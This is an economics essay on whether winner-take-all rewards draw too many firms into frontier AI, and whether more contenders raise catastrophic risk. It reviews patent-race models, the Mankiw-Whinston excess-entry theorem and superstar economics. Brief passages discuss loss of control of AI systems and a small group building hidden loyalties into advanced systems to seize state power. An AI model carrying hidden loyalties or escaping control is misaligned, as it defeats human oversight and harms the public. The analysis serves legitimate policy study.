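# Excess entry into winner-take-all markets and the number of frontier AI contenders

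## The question and the concepts it needs

Excess entry occurs when more firms join a market than would be best for buyers and sellers together. Economists have looked for it mainly in markets where a firm must spend heavily before it can sell anything. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, showed that when a newcomer causes existing firms to produce less, its entry is worth more to itself than to society. Related work covers markets that pay by rank, where finishing slightly ahead earns far more than finishing slightly behind. Training the most capable AI models seems to have both features, since starting is very expensive and firms expect much of the reward to go to the leader.

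The first question, about waste, is whether the rewards of frontier AI draw in too many firms and too many skilled people, all chasing the same money. The second, about danger, is whether each additional firm raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of a powerful AI system. The questions are separate, since the answer to either can be yes while the answer to the other is no, but they are easy to confuse because a yes to either seems to recommend fewer firms.

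### Waste without danger, and danger without waste

Having too many radio stations may waste resources, but it doesn't endanger anyone. A new station that plays much the same songs as its neighbours takes most of its listeners from them, yet it needs its own studio, transmitter and staff. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* uses data from 135 American metropolitan markets to estimate how much this duplication costs.

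In the reverse case, a new AI firm sells a model worth far more to its buyers than everything the firm spent on it, so the market gains from its entry, but the firm may also add to the risk of a disaster that would also harm people who never bought anything. Wioletta Dziuda, an economist quoted by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), makes this point about an economic model she built with two colleagues. She says that competition often benefits consumers and spurs innovation, but that it can also give firms a reason to cut corners on safety in a race with enormous rewards for being first.

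Separating waste from danger is partly an accounting choice, since one could count the expected damage from a catastrophe as a cost of supplying AI and treat danger as a very large kind of waste. Keeping them separate is more useful because the remedies differ. A merger of two firms with near-identical products may save money without slowing anyone down, and a speed limit on all firms may leave their number unchanged. The two problems can still share a cause, since a large prize for being ahead both attracts entrants and makes existing firms hurry. Proving that the prize is large therefore doesn't establish whether there are too many firms or whether they are moving dangerously fast.

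### The economic terms

A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare introduces entry using old-fashioned steel plants. A steel firm must build a plant before it can sell any steel. The cost of the plant is its **fixed cost of entry**, the amount a firm must spend to enter the market regardless of how much it sells. Under **free entry**, any firm may build a plant, and firms keep building until the next one would lose money. **Total surplus** is the value buyers get from the steel minus the full cost of supplying it, including the plants.

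An example with invented numbers shows how the three are related. Buyers value a year's steel at $100 million more than the ore, fuel and wages that go into it. The sellers collect all of that $100 million and share it equally, and each plant costs $20 million a year. Free entry then brings in five plants, each of which just covers its cost, because a sixth would reduce each plant's share to less than $17 million. Total surplus is zero, since the five plants together cost $100 million. A single plant big enough to serve everyone would have left a surplus of $80 million, so four of the five plants are excess entry.

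The extra four plants entered because of business stealing, the part of an entrant's gain that is taken from existing firms rather than newly created. In this example, it is the entire gain of every plant after the first. The problem is usually less severe in real markets, where new firms push prices down, so that people buy more, or offer something different. Either effect can offset the loss.

An **externality** is an effect of a decision that the decider ignores because it falls on somebody else, such as smoke from a steel plant that dirties the neighbours' washing. Business stealing is an externality on rivals. The **hazard externality** is the part of the disaster risk created by one firm's speed that falls on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a catastrophe at any one lab as wiping out every lab's stake in the future. With three equal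 labs, each takes account of only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The labs do not count harm to the public, so even a cartel that maximised their joint payoff would ignore some of the danger.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of choices at which nobody gains by changing only their own. When everyone in a stadium is standing, nobody sees better by sitting down alone, though everyone would be more comfortable if they all sat. A race to the bottom works the same way: each competitor cuts its precautions to keep up with the rest, though all of them would prefer that nobody had.

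A **rank-based prize** is a reward for finishing ahead of others, whatever the quality of the result. The two-player game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment with AI models as players, has such a prize. Each round, a company moves forward one step if it develops safely and one and a half if it does not. The leader takes the prize when the race stops, so a company on 9.5 steps wins the whole prize against a company on 9. Unsafe moves in that game endanger only the company that makes them, so the game has no hazard externality, whereas frontier AI may well have both a rank-based prize and a hazard externality.

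### Who counts as a contender

A frontier AI contender is an organisation that trains AI models at or close to the current best level of capability. The number of contenders depends heavily on how close they must be. Counts in the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* range from 47 developers of language models in April 2026 to 8 whose models gave the best performance available at their price. Those 8 may not all make the most capable models, since a cheap model of middling ability can be the best at its price. Gan's main calculations use three companies, a number taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026, but they include the chip maker Nvidia and no Chinese developers.

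The right cut-off for counting contenders depends on the question. A count used to measure waste should include everyone who paid the entry cost to compete for the reward, even firms that never caught up, because they also used up money and years of researchers' work. If the concern is danger, the count should include the organisations whose models could do catastrophic harm, and perhaps also those close enough behind to make the leaders hurry.

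The capability needed to be "close to the best" rises as models improve, but the level at which a model becomes dangerous may stay fixed. If so, the number of organisations above the dangerous level can keep growing even though the number at the frontier does not change.

### Three ways a larger number could raise the risk

More contenders could mean more independent chances of an accident, less care by each contender, and earlier arrival of dangerous capabilities.

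The first is simple probability. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each contender has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. One contender escapes with probability 0.98, and *N* of them all escape with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.02)^*N*

which comes to 5.9 percent for three contenders and 14.9 percent for eight. For all 47 developers in the OECD's wider count it would be 61 percent, an absurd figure that comes from giving a small developer the same 2 percent as a market leader.

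This arithmetic assumes that the accidents are independent and that nobody's behaviour changes as the number of contenders grows. Both assumptions are doubtful. Contenders train similar models by similar methods, so a flaw in one is likely to be present in others. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes such correlation in its model for this reason. If the correlation is perfect, so that all contenders' systems are safe or all are unsafe, the total risk stays at 2 percent however many contenders there are. The danger may also depend on the leader alone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two competing firms, the chance of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what is safe. A laggard then adds to the risk only if it makes the leader go faster.

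Adding contenders makes it more likely that at least one will misjudge the risks or be careless, just as it makes an accident more likely. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who all want the common good, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each follows its own judgement, the step is taken more often than it should be, because one agent who overrates the benefits is enough. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that skips precautions, and that team then wins. If one team in ten skipped precautions (again an invented number), a group of three would include at least one such team 27 percent of the time, and a group of eight 57 percent of the time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)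 applies this argument to states. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed worse, and several powers doing so would amount to "global Russian roulette".

The claim that each contender takes less care is about incentives, and it could hold even if accidents were perfectly correlated. The model behind Dziuda's remark comes from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In it, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond the human level. Dividing the industry among more contenders, which is called fragmentation, moves resources from safety to speed and raises the danger that comes with AGI. Choi and colleagues also find a race to the bottom, but through a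 different mechanism. In their model, two firms choose when to release a product that may be unsafe, and the early firm wins a larger share of the market. Both may then release immediately, even though they would jointly earn more by waiting for tests. Correlation between the two products' safety makes this outcome more likely, because being early is worth most when both products turn out to be safe. Similarity between contenders can therefore increase the pressure to cut corners, even though it weakens the accident arithmetic.

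A contender can reach the dangerous stage sooner without cutting its safety budget, so earlier arrival is a separate problem from carelessness. More contenders tend to bring earlier arrival even if none of them tries harder, just as the fastest of eight runners usually beats the fastest of three. Competition may also make each one try harder. One of Gan's illustrative calculations covers the time from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 27.7 months with two labs, 18 with three and 14.6 with four or five. Gan set the 18 months in advance to match the three-company scenario, so only the differences from it are results. The calculation isolates the effect of speed by assuming that each lab always gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and that, if all labs move at the same given pace, the total hazard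 doesn't depend on how many there are. It therefore leaves out extra accidents and cuts in the safety budget.

In Gan's model, speed matters even if the same capabilities arrive in the end, because safety knowledge builds up month by month and a slower industry is better prepared for each new level of capability. Delay also has a downside, because people live for longer with systems that are already somewhat dangerous. When Gan removes safety learning from the model, only that downside remains, and slowing down makes things worse. The case against early arrival therefore depends on a belief that the extra months would produce useful safety work.

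### Forces in the other direction

Contenders can learn from one another. In the model of Choi and colleagues, releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and if two products are similar, the second firm learns from the first one's experience. Each firm may even hold back so that the other releases first. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", where "entry" means early release, not the number of firms. Researchers at the organisation Forethought point out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note, that competitors also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety work in order to look responsible. They add that firms will build safer products to the extent that customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

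For eight independent contenders to carry the same total risk as three at 2 percent each, these effects would have to lower each contender's risk to about 0.75 percent. Learning on that scale is conceivable for faults that show up in small accidents. It is much harder to believe for a fault that first appears as a catastrophe, and Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and do no further harm.

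Variety in contenders' approaches makes it less likely that all their systems fail at once but more likely that at least one does. If hospitals and banks all rely on a few AI systems, one bug can disrupt them together, and a wider range of suppliers makes that less likely. But contenders that work in different ways also fail in different ways, so their accidents are closer to independent, as in the 2 percent example. Variety therefore helps against a breakdown of services, where simultaneous failure is probably what matters, but hurts where a single failure may be enough, as with an AI system that escapes control.

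The last force concerns power. Forethought's researchers argue that a single Western project would hold far more power than any one of several, and that fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. With a single project, a small group could also more easily build hidden loyalties into the most advanced systems and use them to seize control of a state. That would be a different kind of catastrophe from an accident or a loss of control, and the number of contenders that minimizes the risk of one may not minimize the risk of the other.

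## Patent races and the excess-entry theorem, 1979–1986

Economists developed the theory of excess entry in a few articles between 1979 and 1986. The firms in these articles cannot cause a disaster, so the articles are mainly relevant to whether entry is wasteful. The earliest articles, on patent races, also examine how the date of an invention changes when more firms pursue it, which is relevant to the danger of an invention arriving too early.

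### Research that firms pay for in advance

A patent race is a model in which several firms pay for research and only the first to succeed receives a reward. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) modelled *N* identical firms that each decide, once and for all, how hard to work on the same invention. Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), put this model and its successors into a common notation, which the formulas below largely follow.

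A firm's effort, *x*, is its rate of success. At *x* = 0.5 a year, a firm has about a 4 percent chance of making the invention in the next month if nobody has made it yet. Each firm pays the full cost of its effort, *c*(*x*), on the first day. The winner gets a prize worth *V* on the day of the invention, the losers get nothing, and all firms discount the future at rate *r*.

Let *X* be the efforts of all the firms added together. If their luck is independent, the chance that nobody has succeeded by time *t* is e^(−*Xt*). The chance that our firm wins at about that moment is *x* times as large, and discounting shrinks the prize by a factor of e^(−*rt*). Adding this up over all possible dates gives an expected prize of *xV*/(*r* + *X*). The firm's payoff in Loury's model is therefore

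*xV* / (*r* + *X*) − *c*(*x*)

Without discounting, the race works like a raffle in which a firm's chance of winning is *x*/*X*, its share of all the effort. An extra rival adds tickets, which lowers each ticket's chance of winning but not its price, so each firm buys fewer.

A firm responds to stronger competition by trying harder only if its effort exceeds that of all its rivals combined by more than the discount rate. When there are two or more identical firms, none meets this condition, so in Loury's equilibrium an additional firm always reduces the effort of each. As long as firms react only mildly to one another, these reductions are smaller than the newcomer's contribution, so total effort rises and the invention comes sooner.

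### Research that firms pay for until somebody wins

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed only the way in which firms pay. Each firm now spends a fixed sum *f* at the start and then *c*(*x*) per year until some firm succeeds, at which point all of them stop. The payoff becomes

(*xV* − *c*(*x*)) / (*r* + *X*) − *f*

The term *r* + *X* now divides the running cost as well as the prize, because a rival's success ends the firm's spending along with its hopes. The firm's best effort satisfies

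*c*′(*x*) = *V* − (*xV* − *c*(*x*)) / (*r* + *X*)

The left side is the cost of slightly more effort. The right side is the prize minus the value of still being in the race, which a firm gives up when it wins. An extra rival lowers the value of staying in the race because someone else is more likely to win it. This raises the gain from winning today, so every firm tries harder. The invention again comes sooner, because there are more firms and each works faster.

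An example with invented numbers shows how much the two models differ. The prize is $1 billion, and an effort of *x* costs *x*²/2 billion dollars, paid once in Loury's model and every year in Lee and Wilde's. There is no discounting and no fixed entry cost.

| | Loury, 2 firms | Loury, 5 firms | Lee and Wilde, 2 firms | Lee and Wilde, 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each firm (success rate per year) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
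| Expected wait for the invention | 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | 2.7 months |
| Expected spending of each firm | $125 million | $80 million | $167 million | $89 million |
| Expected spending of all firms | $250 million | $400 million | $333 million | $444 million |

As more firms enter, effort per firm moves in opposite directions in the two models, but each firm's total spending falls in both. Under Lee and Wilde's assumptions, a firm in the larger race spends at a higher rate but for a much shorter time. A well-known survey by Kamien and Schwartz had called the two results opposite, which Vickers thought somewhat misleading because the survey compared a lump sum with a rate of spending. Citing the economist Jennifer Reinganum, he added that a firm's expected total spending could well fall in Lee and Wilde's model. Waste depends on what all the firms spend together, which rises in both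 models in the example. Danger depends more on how long the invention takes to arrive, and perhaps also on how hard each firm is pushing when it does.

In practice, a firm buys laboratories and equipment at the outset and pays researchers until the race is over. Vickers modeled both kinds of spending and found that, even under strong simplifying assumptions, an extra rival could either raise or lower a firm's spending. The only definite result was that spending on equipment and spending on researchers would move in the same direction.

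Reinganum's own model of 1981 and 1982 supports Lee and Wilde less than it appears to. Firms in it can change their effort over time, and more rivals again mean more effort. Vickers noticed, however, that the firms discount their costs but not the prize, which is one reason their effort keeps rising. When he discounted both and removed the race's final date, effort became constant and equal to that in a special case of Lee and Wilde's model.

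In this literature, more firms don't always produce an invention sooner. In *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz describe a case where the amount of research does not depend on the number of firms. A claim that more contenders will produce an invention sooner therefore depends on how firms compete, and showing that there is a race isn't enough to establish it.

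### Why a race attracts too many firms

The winner of a patent race collects the whole prize even if a rival would have made the same invention a week later, but society gains only from having the invention a week earlier. Sah and Stiglitz likewise describe the social return in some patent races as the extra present value of having the invention earlier.

The size of the gap follows from Loury's payoff. Suppose that one more firm joins *N* others, all making the same effort *x*, and that nobody changes their plans. The part of the newcomer's expected prize that is new value, and not a transfer from its rivals, is

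*r* / (*r* + *Nx*)

In the five-firm race in the second column of the table, with a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a sixth firm making the same effort would shorten the expected wait from six months to five. Having a $1 billion invention a month earlier is worth about $4 million. The sixth firm's expected prize is about $163 million and its research costs $80 million, so it enters, and about $76 million of that spending is wasted.

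Each firm in a patent race ignores the harm its effort does to the others' chances of winning. Loury found that, for any fixed number of firms, each therefore invests more than is best for society. Free entry then brings in too many firms. Entry stops at a finite number only if a laboratory's first dollars are its least productive, as when it must buy instruments before it can discover anything. If returns diminish from the first dollar, every newcomer can expect some profit from a small enough effort, so firms keep entering without limit.

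Lee and Wilde reported that two of Loury's four main conclusions depend on how firms pay for their research. The first is the fall in effort per firm. The second is that, with free entry, laboratories are too small to produce effort at the lowest unit cost; in Lee and Wilde's model, they operate beyond that scale. Lee and Wilde did not find that the change in payment affected the conclusions about overinvestment and excess entry.

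Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) reached a less definite answer in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*. They concluded that competition in research raises the level of innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level". Research left to the market could be too fast and involve too little risk-taking. Risk here means the uncertainty of research projects, not accidents, so the concern is that firms avoid long shots. According to Vickers, they assumed that each firm ignores its small effect on the industry's total effort. Under that assumption, every laboratory is the efficient size, but there can be too many or too few of them.

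Too few firms can enter a race when the winner captures only part of an invention's value. The arithmetic above assumes that the prize equals the invention's worth to society. If the public gained twenty times as much as the winner, the month saved by the sixth firm would be worth about $80 million, which is what its research costs. The argument that entry is wasteful is therefore strongest where the winner captures most of the value, or where so many firms are already racing that one more hardly changes the date of the invention.

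In all these models, a firm's chance of success depends only on its present effort, so a firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to the invention than one that has just started. This simplification makes the models less useful for studying long contests, and it is why Vickers remarked that they are not, strictly speaking, models of races.

John Vickers and Christopher Harris built models of races in which a firm's past work brings it closer to winning. In one model, which has no uncertainty, a firm that gets far enough ahead makes its rival give up, and then continues as though it were alone. In others, where research proceeds in uncertain stages, firms compete hardest when they are level and, in the version closest to a patent race, also when few stages remain. More firms can therefore start a race than are still competing hard near its end. If so, duplicated spending is concentrated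 in the early stages, and the pressure to hurry depends on the gap between the leading firms as well as on the number of firms.

The models also assume, for simplicity, that each firm's luck is independent of the others'. Vickers relaxed this assumption and found that the number of active competitors falls as the firms' fortunes become more closely correlated. If laboratories succeed or fail together because they follow the same approach, one that has fallen behind has little hope of a lucky win, so fewer firms think it worth taking part.

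### The theorem of Mankiw and Whinston

Only one firm wins a patent race, but an entrant can also take business from rivals in a market where every firm sells something. In the 1970s, Spence, and Dixit and Stiglitz, found cases in which too few firms enter such markets. By the mid-1980s, von Weizsäcker and Perry had found a tendency toward too many when all firms sell the same product. Mankiw and Whinston found the common cause of these results without specifying how the firms compete.

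Their model has two stages. First, an unlimited supply of identical firms decide whether to enter, and each one that does pays an entry cost *K*. Then the *N* firms that entered compete in some way, and each ends up making the same quantity, *q*. Production costs *c*(*q*), and the market price *P* falls as total output rises. Each firm's profit is

π = *Pq* − *c*(*q*) − *K*

Mankiw and Whinston compare the outcome under free entry with the choice of a planner who wants the largest total surplus but can control only the number of firms. Economists call this choice "second best", since a planner who could also dictate output would do better. After entry, the firms charge whatever prices their rivalry leads to. The restriction on the planner is realistic because, as Mankiw and Whinston point out, quoting the economist F. M. Scherer, a few large firms may each avoid cutting prices because they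 expect retaliation, and this is legal so long as they decide independently.

The argument needs three assumptions. Total output rises when more firms enter but never exceeds some limit. Output per firm falls when more firms enter, which is called business stealing. And price is never below marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

Let *W* stand for total surplus, and let *N* increase slightly, treating it for the moment as a number that need not be whole. Total output changes for two reasons: the newcomer makes *q*, and each of the *N* existing firms changes its output by d*q*/d*N*, which is negative. Buyers value each unit at the margin at *P*. The change in surplus is therefore

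*P* × (*q* + *N* d*q*/d*N*) − *c*(*q*) − *N* *c*′(*q*) d*q*/d*N* − *K*

Collecting the terms that belong to the newcomer gives

*W*′(*N*) = π + *N* (*P* − *c*′(*q*)) d*q*/d*N*

The newcomer considers only its own profit, π, while the planner also counts the output that the other firms withdraw. Each withdrawn unit would have been worth *P* to a buyer and would have cost *c*′(*q*) to make, so society loses the difference. Existing firms also lose revenue because the price falls on everything they still sell, but buyers gain the same amount, so this loss cancels out.

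At the planner's best number of firms, *W*′(*N*) is zero. Its second term is negative whenever business stealing occurs and the price exceeds marginal cost, so π must be positive there, and outsiders still want to enter. Each further entrant reduces every firm's profit by lowering the price and taking away sales that earned a margin. Free entry stops only when profit reaches zero, so it produces more firms than the planner would choose, which is Mankiw and Whinston's Proposition 1.

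### A market with room for three firms

Mankiw and Whinston illustrate the theorem with Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to make, given what the others are making, and the price settles where everything sells. Demand is a straight line and marginal cost is constant. In such a market the best number of firms, *N*\*, and the number under free entry, *N*ᵉ, are linked by

(*N*ᵉ + 1)² = (*N*\* + 1)³

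If three firms would be best, seven enter. If five would be best, the formula gives 13.7, and thirteen enter because a fourteenth would lose money. If eight would be best, twenty-six enter.

As an example of the first case, suppose that the price starts at $10 and falls by $1 for every million units on sale, that each unit costs $2 to make, and that entry costs $1 million.

| | 3 firms | 4 firms | 7 firms |
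|---|---|---|---|
| Output of each firm (million units) | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Total output (million units) | 6 | 6.4 | 7 |
| Price | $4.00 | $3.60 | $3.00 |
| Profit of each firm after entry cost | $3 million | $1.56 million | $0 |
| Buyers' surplus | $18 million | $20.48 million | $24.5 million |
| Total surplus | $27 million | $26.72 million | $24.5 million |

The fourth firm makes 1.6 million units, but the other three cut their output by a total of 1.2 million in response, so the market gains only 0.4 million. Buyers value these extra units at about $720,000 more than they cost to produce, which is less than the $1 million cost of entry. The fourth firm still earns $1.56 million, mostly from sales the others would have made.

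With seven firms instead of three, buyers gain $6.5 million but the firms lose $9 million in profit, and the $2.5 million difference is the waste. Someone who cared only about buyers would therefore prefer seven firms. The theorem's conclusion that fewer would be better assumes that a dollar of profit counts as much as a dollar saved by a customer.

The waste is also smaller than the number of surplus firms suggests. Mankiw and Whinston measure it against potential surplus, meaning all that buyers would pay above marginal cost if the product sold at marginal cost and entry cost nothing. In the example, potential surplus is $32 million, and the loss is 7.8 percent of that when seven firms enter instead of three, 5.2 percent when thirteen enter instead of five, and 3.8 percent when twenty-six enter instead of eight. Each successive case has more surplus firms, but each firm costs less. A charge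 on entry would reduce the loss in such a market, and abolishing an existing barrier to entry could increase it.

Waste is far greater if the firms don't compete on price at all. Mankiw and Whinston's second example keeps the same demand but lets the entrants act as a cartel, which restricts total output to the monopoly level however many members it has. In dollars, the cartel sells 4 million units at $6 and earns $16 million before entry costs. One firm could do all of this after paying the $1 million entry cost once. Under free entry, sixteen firms join, and their entry costs use up the entire monopoly profit. Buyers gain nothing, since price and output don't change. Total surplus is $8 million, compared with $23 million under a single firm. As the entry cost shrinks, the loss approaches half of potential surplus, because more firms enter to divide the same profit.

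Mankiw and Whinston compare the cartel case to Richard Posner's 1975 account, in which firms spend the value of a monopoly on competing to obtain it. The cartel is also the case closest to the patent race. In both, the total prize hardly grows when another firm enters, so nearly all of an entrant's gain comes at the expense of other firms. Unlike extra firms in a patent race, extra cartel members don't make anything happen sooner.

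### Where the theorem fails

The proof allowed the number of firms to be a fraction, but real firms are indivisible. A single firm may decline to enter even though its product would be worth more than it costs, because the firm cannot capture the full benefit to buyers. In the cartel example, this happens whenever entry costs more than $16 million but less than $24 million. Nobody enters because the monopoly profit would not cover the cost, even though one firm's entry would make buyers and sellers together better off.

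Mankiw and Whinston's Proposition 2 limits this error. Under the same three assumptions, free entry never produces fewer than *N*\* − 1 firms. In outline, the planner wants the *N*\*th firm only if the output it adds, valued at the price before it entered, covers its costs. The *N*\* − 1 firms already in the market were selling at that price and each making at least as much output, so they cannot have been losing money, and at least that many will enter.

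Having one firm too few can still cause a large loss. Suppose that a lone firm charges the monopoly price, while two firms would undercut each other until the price equalled marginal cost. The second firm stays out because it would earn nothing to cover its entry cost. With the dollar figures used above, total surplus is $23 million with one firm and would be $30 million with two. The loss is $7 million, or 22 percent of potential surplus, nearly three times the loss from the four excess firms in the Cournot example. As the entry cost approaches zero, the loss approaches 25 percent. Mankiw and Whinston cite simulations by Perry in which too little entry is an important problem only if free entry yields one or two firms. Mistakenly keeping firms out would also do the most damage in those markets.

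Product variety can overturn the theorem altogether. Suppose that firms sell different products and that buyers like having a choice. An entrant then creates some value which it cannot charge for, and the formula for the change in total surplus gains a third term:

*W*′(*N*) = entrant's profit − value of the output that others withdraw + value of variety that the entrant doesn't collect

The two added terms have opposite effects. In a common model of buyers' tastes, the value of each product grows with its quantity raised to a power β, which is less than one, and an entrant's revenue is exactly the fraction β of the value it adds. If β is 0.8, for instance, the entrant collects 80 percent of that value.

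Spence combined this form with an assumption about how firms choose their quantities. In his model, the value of variety always outweighs business stealing, so too few firms enter. Koenker and Perry kept his description of buyers but changed how firms respond to one another, and found ranges in which too many enter. Mankiw and Whinston kept Spence's assumptions about firms but changed those about buyers, and found a case in which too many always enter. The answer therefore depends on small changes in assumptions that are hard to check. For markets with varied products, the theory identifies what to measure but cannot predict whether too many or too few firms will enter.

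Two further exceptions follow from the formula for identical products. In the first, firms act as price-takers, meaning that each treats the market price as beyond its influence. They produce until price equals marginal cost, so *P* − *c*′(*q*) is zero. Existing firms still lose sales to a newcomer, but this business stealing is harmful only when price exceeds marginal cost. Here the output they withdraw was worth only what it cost to make, so free entry gives exactly the right number of firms, apart from the problem that firms are indivisible.

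Excess entry also matters little when entry is very cheap, even if far too many firms enter. If the entry cost in the Cournot example fell from $1 million to $10,000, seventy-nine firms would enter where eighteen would be best, but the loss would be only 1.6 percent of potential surplus. Mankiw and Whinston state in Proposition 3 that the loss disappears entirely as the entry cost goes to zero, provided that the price gets ever closer to marginal cost as firms multiply. Thin margins on limited output leave the industry little operating profit, and under free entry firms cannot spend more on entering than they expect to earn afterwards. Cartels don't meet the condition, because their margins never shrink. The proposition doesn't show that the loss is small in markets where firms must spend billions to take part.

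### Later extensions

Mankiw and Whinston assumed that the cost of making an extra unit never falls as a firm grows, which isn't true of many industries. In *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014) allowed for a limited degree of increasing returns, where larger producers have lower unit costs, and found that the result for Cournot markets still holds. As long as entrants steal business, free entry brings in more firms than a planner who controls only entry would choose. A planner who also controls output has less need of competition, since he can order the firms to produce more, and free entry exceeds his preferred number whether or not entrants steal business. In one of their examples, the planner who controls only entry would choose the same number of firms as free entry provides.

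Amir and colleagues also confirmed the mirror image of the theorem, that too few firms enter if entry causes existing firms to produce more. Mukherjee (2005) observes in *Entry in a Stackelberg perfect equilibrium* that a rival's output can make it profitable for a firm to expand its own when a given percentage cut in price always raises sales by the same percentage.

Mukherjee's main result is that entry into a market with a dominant firm always increases total surplus if the incumbent commits to its output first and demand is linear. Peter Klemperer had shown in 1988 that when the two firms choose their outputs at the same time, a newcomer with much higher costs can reduce total surplus by taking over production from the lower-cost incumbent. An incumbent that commits first has a reason to produce a lot, since a large output leaves less room for the newcomer. With linear demand, it never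 produces less than it did as a monopolist, so the newcomer's production adds to total output.

In the dollar example, the incumbent would keep making 4 million units, a newcomer with equal costs would add 2 million, and total surplus before entry costs would rise from $24 million to $30 million. The newcomer would earn only $4 million of the extra $6 million. Mukherjee's model shows that business stealing depends on how established firms respond, and that an industry with a clear leader may respond differently from an industry of equals. Because the model has a single entrant and no entry cost, it cannot show how many entrants would be too many.

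Other economists have looked for insufficient entry even in markets where firms steal business from one another. A 2010 article by Mukherjee concerns external economies of scale, where an industry's growth lowers costs for every firm in it, for example by training a pool of skilled workers. An entrant then takes business from its rivals but also lowers their costs. The title of a 2024 discussion paper, *Business Stealing + Economic Rent = Insufficient Entry?*, suggests another possibility. Economic rent is a payment above the minimum that a supplier or worker would have accepted. An entrant counts it as a cost, but for society it is only a transfer. If such payments make up enough of the cost of entry, a firm may stay out even though it would add more value than the resources it would use up.

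## Frank and Cook on winner-take-all markets, 1981–2013

The firms in Mankiw and Whinston's theorem are identical, so they share their market equally. When sellers differ in quality, the best one may take nearly all of it. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how this can happen even if the best seller is only slightly better than the next. In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued that such rewards attract too many contestants and lead each of them to spend too much on winning. Their argument concerns people choosing careers more than firms choosing markets, so it bears most directly on whether frontier AI draws in too much talent.

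### How a small lead becomes a large income

Perri (2011), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, traces Rosen's result to two conditions. Buyers must care enough about quality that a larger amount of mediocre work doesn't make up for a lack of good work. One seller must be able to serve much of the market at little extra cost. Recordings let a singer do this, but a dentist has to do each filling individually.

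Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people would each pay up to $10 to hear the best singer and $9.50 to hear the second best. If both perform only in 1,000-seat halls and fill them, the best singer earns $10,000 a night and the second best earns $9,500. Recording lets everyone buy the best singer's record, and copies cost almost nothing to make. The second singer would accept any price above zero, so the best one can charge only 50 cents, but she sells a million records and earns $500,000. Her rival earns nothing, even though their talents still differ by only 5 percent.

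The low price in this example reflects an objection that the economist Moshe Adler raised in 2006. If several sellers are nearly equally good, competition keeps the price close to cost, so a "superstar" may make most of the sales but little profit. A small lead is therefore worth a lot only when the audience is very large. With 10,000 listeners instead of a million, the best singer would earn only $5,000 from her record.

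Perri also shows that very unequal incomes can arise without Rosen's conditions. Nobody can copy a live concert cheaply, yet the top 5 percent of artists took 62 percent of American concert revenue in 1982 and 84 percent in 2003, according to the economist Alan Krueger. In Perri's model, a product that is twice as good sells for twice the price. If costs rise with the square of output, its seller also sells twice as much and so takes in four times the revenue. But a seller whose product is 5 percent better takes in only about 10 percent more, and revenue doesn't depend on rank. Large income gaps therefore don't prove that pay in a profession depends on rank, as Frank and Cook's argument about waste requires.

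### Pay by rank and why it spread

In 2007, Frank explained to Congress how winner-take-all markets differ from piece-rate pay. Under a piece rate, a worker who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns one percent more than a colleague who assembles 100. In a winner-take-all market, a difference that small can decide who gets nearly all the money. Cook and Frank use the economists' term "tournament" for this kind of contest, with many contestants and few winners, when writing about competition for places at elite colleges.

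Frank and Cook attribute the spread of winner-take-all markets to technology, trade and changing social norms. *Winner-Take-All Markets*, the first chapter of their book, lists law, journalism, medicine, investment banking, publishing and higher education among the affected fields. The encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society* adds that English has become an almost universal language and that people around the world increasingly share a popular culture. These changes let the best seller reach more buyers, which is Rosen's second condition. Frank and Cook (2013), in an article with the same title as the chapter, conclude that the distribution of opportunities has been changing but the distribution of talent has not.

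A bigger opportunity can raise the value of talent even when nobody can copy the work. As Frank later put it, a gifted salesperson produces far more by selling securities to sovereign wealth funds than by selling children's shoes. Economists study such cases with assignment models, which match people of different ability to jobs of different importance. *Superstars & Mediocrities* (Autor, 2026), a set of MIT lecture slides, traces these models from Jan Tinbergen in the 1950s through Rosen to studies from 2008 onward that gave them more empirical support. The slides contrast this explanation of chief executives' pay with one based on the conflict of interest between executives and company owners.

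According to an essay in The American Prospect, Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, had blamed high pay on a lack of effective competition, since people who hire a lawyer, a doctor or an executive rarely know who else could do the job. Frank and Cook think nearly the opposite, that employers now compete harder for a few top people. Better information about candidates should lower top pay if Bok is right, but could raise it if Frank and Cook are.

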